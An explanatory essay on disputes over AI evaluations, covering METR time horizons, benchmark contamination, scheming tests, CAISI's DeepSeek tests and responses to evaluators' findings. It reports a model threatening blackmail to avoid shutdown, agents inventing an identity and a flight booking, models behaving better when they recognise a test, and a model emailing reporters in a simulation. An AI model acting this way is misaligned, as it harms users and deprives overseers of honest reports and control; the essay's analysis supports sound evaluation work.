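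OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

Both companies published some results that favoured their rival, and by Calvert's reasoning these are the most believable. But OpenAI built its test of conflicting instructions from conversations its staff had devised against particular models, then replayed them to others. OpenAI says it aimed the examples at its own models, so it expected Claude to do well. Anthropic used Claude as the scorer, which raises a similar doubt, although the scorer usually could not see which model it was grading. Neither company was trying to make precise comparisons.

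By summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) was running simulations of misbehaviour on models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Because a company has a stake in how its competitors rank, another team would need to run the same simulations and get the same ranking before the results could serve as common ground.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the benchmark based on how long tasks take humans, may be the one that people in the AI dispute cite most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

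1. METR collects tasks with clear success criteria, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it estimates how long a human would need.
3. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
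5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. In terms of odds, it says that

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*s*</sup>,

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 and ¼, and the curve through those two points is 4 / *t*, with *t* in hours. The 50% horizon is four hours, where the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is one hour. If the curve holds for very short tasks, the 99% horizon is 4/99 of an hour, or about two and a half minutes.

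All three figures describe the same agent, so someone impressed by AI can say it does half a day's work, while a sceptic can say it is dependable only for tasks of a few minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Why both sides cite it

People who expect AI to transform the world soon cite METR's finding that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Their opponents cite METR's warnings on the same page that the tasks are cleaner than real jobs, that agents do worse on messier ones, and that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

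Small differences in the trend can change forecasts greatly. A four-hour horizon that doubles every four months will reach 256 hours in two years, or more than six working weeks, while one that doubles every 6.8 months will reach about 46 hours, or just over one working week. Analysts have quoted both rates for METR's data, over different periods. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements are compatible with several shapes of growth, which would lead to very different forecasts.

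*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues instead that METR's estimates are too low. Human contractors also often fail at long tasks, so the paper compares the AI's success rate with theirs rather than with a fixed 50%. By that measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

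The human times are the least certain part. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. If the 16-hour tasks in the example really take eight hours, the 50% horizon falls from four hours to about 2.8 with the same AI results.

METR's test is also running out of hard tasks. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) explains that as models approach this limit, the results depend more on how analysts fit the curve. Correcting one mistake in the fitting cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR announced the correction itself and publishes its data and analysis code, so its critics can recalculate the trend. This makes METR a better common source than a company that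 publishes only a score, even though the two sides still draw opposite conclusions from its data.

### Worn-out tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can lose its authority. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a set of 500 software problems checked by human developers. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recorded that September. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

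Memorized solutions raise a model's score, and tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Suppose 10% of the problems have tests that reject every solution except the original programmer's. A model that solved every problem correctly, but differently from the original programmer, would score 90%. A score of 95% would be a reason to suspect memorization, but a score of 80% could still be affected by both faults.

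Keeping the problems secret protects against memorisation, but it matters who holds them. OpenAI partly owns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics used to test its models. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with OpenAI's money and disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. The previous best score was about 2%. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

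In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%, below the score OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had tested a different model, with more computing power, on a different set of problems, so the gap does not prove that it cheated. But outsiders could not tell how much of the gap each difference explained.

Epoch AI has since withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 of the original 300 problems. If a company's model does much worse on those 50 than on the other 250, the company may have trained on the answers. But for a model that solves about half the problems, chance could produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so the hidden set would expose heavy cheating but probably miss a small advantage. An independent owner would protect the benchmark better, and people who write tests are subject to the same conflicts of interest as the evaluators who use them.

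### Models that notice the test

A test can also be unreliable because the AI model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research gave up on drawing conclusions about Claude 4.6 for this reason. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real situations. If it never recognises a test, it has about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 82%.

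Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that made up an identity and applied for an American social security number, while writing that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. In the Singapore–Korea tests, an agent that could not open a booking website invented a flight reservation, explaining that it was in a "demo/test environment". These agents might have refused, or at least reported a failure, if they had believed the situation was real.

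Alarmed people can therefore say that a model passed because it knew about the test, and sceptics can say that a model failed because it thought it was playing a game. Both explanations are sometimes right, so neither side should use them only for results it dislikes. More realistic tools would help. Baek and colleagues used copies of real workplace software and saw open signs that models recognised the test in only one task, flight booking. Models may also recognise a test without saying so, and transcripts would not show this.

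### The chimpanzee paper

Tests of whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue aims their developers do not want, became political in 2025. That July, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared these tests, in *Lessons from a Chimp*, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers had believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues at first believed this of their chimpanzee, Nim, until they studied recordings and found that he was largely imitating his teachers.

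The institute's researchers argued that people studying AI scheming were making similar mistakes by relying too much on striking anecdotes, attributing human traits to models too readily and working without a clear theory of what scheming is. They recommended more rigorous research.

One of Anthropic's 2025 conversations illustrates such critics' concern. GPT-4.1 was playing an AI that controlled a city's water during a drought, and discovered that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums. The Claude-based agent running the simulation then inserted a list of press contacts into the results of a routine command, and GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues themselves call the planted list "somewhat gratuitous". They would need to run the same scenario many times with and without the list to find out how much it mattered.

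David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used the paper to dismiss tests for scheming. It was useful to him because it came from the British institute, which was set up to study dangers from advanced AI and runs such tests itself. That made its criticism harder to discount than an accelerationist's would have been.

Sacks drew a stronger conclusion from the criticism than it supports. A badly designed test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so its result should barely change people's estimates. For example, a reader might think there is a 1% chance that models scheme, then raise his estimate to 8% after a test he believes has a ratio of 9. If he learns that the ratio was really 1.5, he should lower his estimate to about 1.5%. The criticism gives him no reason to go below 1%, because a flawed test that seemed to find scheming is not evidence that models don't scheme.

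The episode is discouraging for evaluators who hope to earn trust by being frank about weak methods, since opponents can quote the criticism and ignore the recommendations. But silence would have been worse, because an opponent who found the same flaws first could have accused the institute of hiding them.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek raised a different problem, because CAISI's own government had a stake in the result. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

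These differences are large, and other people can check them, so a rival could show if CAISI had got a number badly wrong. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a laboratory in Beijing or Geneva could run the same model. CAISI also shares some of its methods. For example, the international exercise on computer security used CAISI's version of one benchmark, which is public.

The choice of what to measure is harder to check. CAISI also tested how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. An American official could reasonably want to know this, but a Chinese institute could just as easily count how often American models repeat Washington's claims. Both counts could be accurate, and each would make the other country's models look bad. CAISI compared price and adoption as well, which matter more to commercial rivalry than to safety.

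In February 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, as well as for sound measurement.

The seismologists who monitored nuclear tests faced a worse rivalry and handled it by including both superpowers in the same group. The AI network has no Chinese member. When it tested safeguards in Mandarin in 2025, Australia ran the independent check. An American and a Chinese institute could exchange tests without China joining the network. Each could nominate half the tests and run all of them on one open model from each country, and the results could be published side by side. Closed American models would be harder to include, because their owners would have to give a Chinese institute access.

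### A laboratory trial

Most AI benchmarks measure a proxy for what people worry about. For example, some people worry that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests. Alarmed people treat these results as a warning, while sceptics reply that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered their plan in advance, then between June and August 2025 randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code.

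Few people completed the core set of tasks, with four (about 5%) succeeding in the group with AI and five (about 7%) in the group without. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

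Both camps can cite the trial accurately. Sceptics can see evidence that models with impressive benchmark scores did not give novices the skills of virologists, while people worried about biological weapons can see a modest benefit from models that are now more than a year old. The researchers wrote that AI did not substantially help novices finish the work but may have helped them a little, and that written tests are no substitute for laboratory trials.

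The trial rules out less than the headline suggests. Of the nine people who finished, four had AI. If AI made no difference, about half of the nine should have had it, and if AI tripled the chance of finishing, about seven should have. This result is about 6.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it tripled the chance, which is fairly strong evidence against a tripling. But it is only about 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the chance. Someone who thought no difference and a doubling equally likely before the trial should still see a 29% chance that AI doubled the rate.

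A larger trial would help, but it would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 7%. Easier tasks would require fewer participants, since more people would finish and a real difference would be easier to see, but a sceptic might object that the tasks no longer resembled making a weapon. Before the trial began, the two camps would have to agree on the tasks and on how large a benefit would count as dangerous. They would also have to agree how long a reassuring result stays valid, because the models in this trial were already several months old when the results came out.

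## What companies and governments did with evaluators' findings

Even an accurate and timely test achieves little if nobody acts on it. A company can respond to a bad result by changing its model or adding safeguards, and a government can restrict the model or write a rule. In November 2026 Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues published a count of how often either had happened, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

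### A count of public responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The researchers then narrowed the list to findings that seemed to call for an answer:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
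| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met significant-risk criteria set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific public response from the company | 25 |

To qualify, an adverse finding had to be based on tests or other observations, concern an identifiable model or developer, and indicate a credible hazard under AI developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks made it harder for a company to dismiss a hazard as imaginary, but it also excluded harms that the frameworks don't cover. Findings about anonymous models would not have qualified either, which presumably excludes the joint tests by Singapore and South Korea.

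To count as a response, a measure had to be proportionate to the risk and specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and credit the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings (86%).

Casper has a stake in this result, since he had already argued that governments should make AI companies disclose more. Other researchers can check whether a public response exists, but deciding whether it is proportionate takes judgement. Critics of the study would have to find adequate responses to at least 65 of the 154 to bring the share without an adequate response below half.

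Governments did little more than companies. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had some uptake in policy, and only one led to binding action. This is partly because few governments had a law that let them take binding action, so the count is a poor measure of how much attention officials gave the findings.

Findings can also attract political attention without being understood. In Anthropic's own 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from switching it off. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* notes that the result came up in Congress, but that most coverage failed to emphasise how hard the researchers had tried to provoke blackmail. One of the researchers defended the experiment as a way to educate people about the risks. A politician who cites such a result as evidence of how models usually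 behave has misunderstood it.

### Fixes that nobody announced

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that a company may fix a problem without saying so. Let *q* be the share of findings that companies properly acted on, and *d* the share of those actions that they announced and credited. The study measured only the product:

*q* × *d* = 25/179 ≈ 14%.

The 14% figure would mean that companies acted on 28% of the findings if they announced half of their fixes, and on nearly all of the findings if they announced one in seven. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, because crediting an evaluator means admitting to a hazard, and describing a fix can help people get around it. The figure could also exaggerate evaluators' influence, since a company might credit an outside finding for a change it had already planned.

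Evaluators themselves disclose some fixes. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. Under the study's rules, such a statement would count only if the company had also described the patch and credited CAISI.

Another example came out on November 18, the day the study appeared. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Its investigators spent less than 12 hours testing each chatbot and got information useful for planning an attack from all four. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes the companies' replies. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which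 operates Grok, mentioned protections they had added since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives.

As described, most of these replies would probably fail the study's test, because the companies wrote about general improvements instead of tying a fix to a finding. OpenAI's replay is the most informative. It shows that a newer model behaves better, but that might have happened without the GAO, and OpenAI ran the test itself. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because the GAO, for good security reasons, withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which results. The public therefore cannot tell whether a particular company fixed its problem.

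Evaluators could test again to find out whether companies had acted on their findings. Gender Shades, a well-known audit, had examined the accuracy of commercial software that classifies faces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Raji and Buolamwini re-tested the software a year later. The companies named in the audit had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company not named in it had made no such improvement. This suggests that publicity caused the improvement, though a comparison with only one unnamed company is weak evidence.

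Researchers could do the same with the 154 unanswered findings wherever the tests are public. They would need new versions of each test, because a company might have trained its model on the old one. They would also need a comparison group of similar unreported faults, since newer models may improve for other reasons. If the reported faults disappeared much faster than the unreported ones, the evaluators were having an effect that the companies had not acknowledged.

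It would be simpler to require AI companies to reply to evaluators' findings. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American transport safety has a mild version of a duty to reply. The board that investigates accidents cannot make anyone follow its advice, but the Transportation Secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days. If AI companies had to reply in the same way, researchers would no longer have to guess *d*.

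Companies have reacted more visibly to incidents than to most evaluations. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after their models misbehaved. That is a large response by the study's standards, and it followed incidents that the companies could hardly call artificial.

### Voluntary pledges and unpassed bills

A company that ignores an evaluator usually breaks no law. In the autumn of 2026, NPR found no law requiring AI companies to use third-party evaluators, although Illinois will require audits from 2028.

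The main American commitment is the accord that President Trump signed on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
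3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord contains no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Under the accord, the auditor also judges a company's controls, which is a narrower job than judging its models. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

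On December 3 the companies promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would audit against. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work.

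Companies varied widely in how well they kept an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. Researchers scored them on eight commitments and gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%. The main weakness of these scores, as with the 86% figure, is that they rely largely on what companies disclose.

The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but does not require it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The code would therefore not have settled any disagreement between SecureBio and OpenAI about whether four days was appropriate.

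Several bills in the US Congress would go further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored one of them, the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, lists its main parts: public reports, whistleblower protections, reports of serious incidents to the Commerce Department, and government power to halt higher-risk models. The version Kyler describes would also override some state laws, but Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

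The AI publication Transformer compared that revision in December with two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

None of these is law, and AI bills have moved slowly. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings in the new Congress because both parties support some rules for frontier models, but it calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). According to AP, Trump has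 bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

Executive Order 14409 gives evaluation some official standing by providing for classified benchmarks and a "trusted partner" status. The status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who deserves it. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for NIST to publish criteria based on what each partner does. Until criteria exist, neither an organisation that loses the status nor its critics can show whether the decision was fair.

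### Bodies that weigh evidence

Some official bodies review other people's research instead of testing AI systems themselves. The best known produces the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. A group of 96 experts had complete control over the contents of its first full edition, published in January 2025. They considered work that had not been peer-reviewed, since excluding it would have left out much recent research on AI. They also judged sources by their originality, their influence, and how openly they described their methods, limitations and opposing views.

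The report separates harms that AI already causes, such as scams and invasions of privacy, from risks with only partial evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. It mostly records disagreement about the second kind in words. The 2025 edition said that expert opinion varied greatly on losing control of AI within several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be severe.

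That description is fair, but it would be equally true if five of the 96 experts thought loss of control likely or if 50 did, and a senator would want to know which. The report could publish each expert's estimate anonymously, as forecasting surveys do. If the experts answered the same questions for each edition, readers could also see whether they were coming to agree and whether a particular evaluator's finding had changed their estimates.

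The United Nations has a newer body with a similar purpose, a 40-member scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each year the panel is supposed to produce a summary of research that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend any. A single summary for 40 people could hide even more disagreement, unless the panel publishes separate estimates or dissenting notes. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members, so the panel was in a political dispute before it had assessed anything.

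Both bodies also depend on the tests other people choose to run. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish about their new models. The companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. Even a neutral panel that relied on system cards would therefore be weighing mostly the companies' own evidence.

### How much evidence to wait for

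People also disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he said policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before making major commitments.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to release. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so a government that acts only on measured harms will neglect the rest.

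A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so nine flights were far too few to show that the shuttle was safe.

Casper and colleagues also compare this to how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they note that AI companies have the same incentive. They point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to AI and technology companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. These ties do not refute the article, but it should have disclosed them.

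The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing, and they disclosed many of their own industry ties. They want better ways to decide whether evidence is credible, and they point to the grading system used in health policy. They also urge governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harms and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms.

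Much of the remaining argument is about cost. If a rule costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* if the danger is real, it is worth adopting when the chance of danger is above *C*/*H*. A testing requirement that costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion in harm is worth adopting if that chance is above 1%. A pause that costs $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in harm needs a chance above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 3% should therefore support the testing requirement and oppose the pause, so it is consistent to require a higher chance of danger for an expensive rule than for a cheap one.

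The results of compulsory evaluation would also help governments decide on the rest of their AI policy. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for rules of this kind and find room for improvement in all seven jurisdictions they examined, including China, the EU and the United States. Bommasani and colleagues would rather governments encourage testing before release than require it, but they too want governments to gather evidence instead of waiting for it.

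Cotra, who takes the danger seriously, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. A law requiring safety certificates now might therefore produce many that mean little. Requiring companies to open their evidence to several evaluators would be safer, because it does not assume that anyone already knows how to interpret that evidence.

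### The evaluator as the next dispute

A neutral evaluator would reduce disagreement when its results are clear. When they are inconclusive, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that evaluations show 20% of models to be seriously dangerous and 20% to be safe, and are inconclusive for the other 60%. If companies may release a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous, they can release 80% of models. If they must first show that a model is safe, the same results allow them to release only 20%.

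*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to evaluations largely on the grounds that they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. It suggests that caution should be the starting point when experts warn of extinction and agree on little else. Evaluators cannot answer this objection with better tests, because legislators decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. Schiff's bill would at least make that decision openly, by requiring approval before release.

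Opponents can also attack the evaluator. Eastland reports that Trump's officials distrusted the groups best qualified to assess AI because many had ties to effective altruism, and that these ties once threatened to rule them out. Sacks, who was at the lunch where Trump signed the accord, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump endorsed auditors anyway, two weeks after calling an AI takeover a hoax. That is a real change, but he accepted audits only in principle, without accepting the result of one. The old suspicions could easily return when an auditor reports something alarming about an American company.

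The GAO belongs to neither the AI companies nor a camp in the AI debate. In responding to its investigation, Anthropic and OpenAI questioned its methods but not its motives. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. OpenAI asked which details of the plans had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators.

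Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who had requested the investigation, still used the findings to argue that the threat was "no longer theoretical", and she promised an early hearing on AI in the committee she will chair. Anthropic had questioned whether the chatbots gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope. Hassan could ask for such a comparison before she drafts a law, in which some investigators would use a chatbot and others only a search engine, as in the laboratory trial with novices. The GAO and the companies could agree beforehand on how large a difference would matter.
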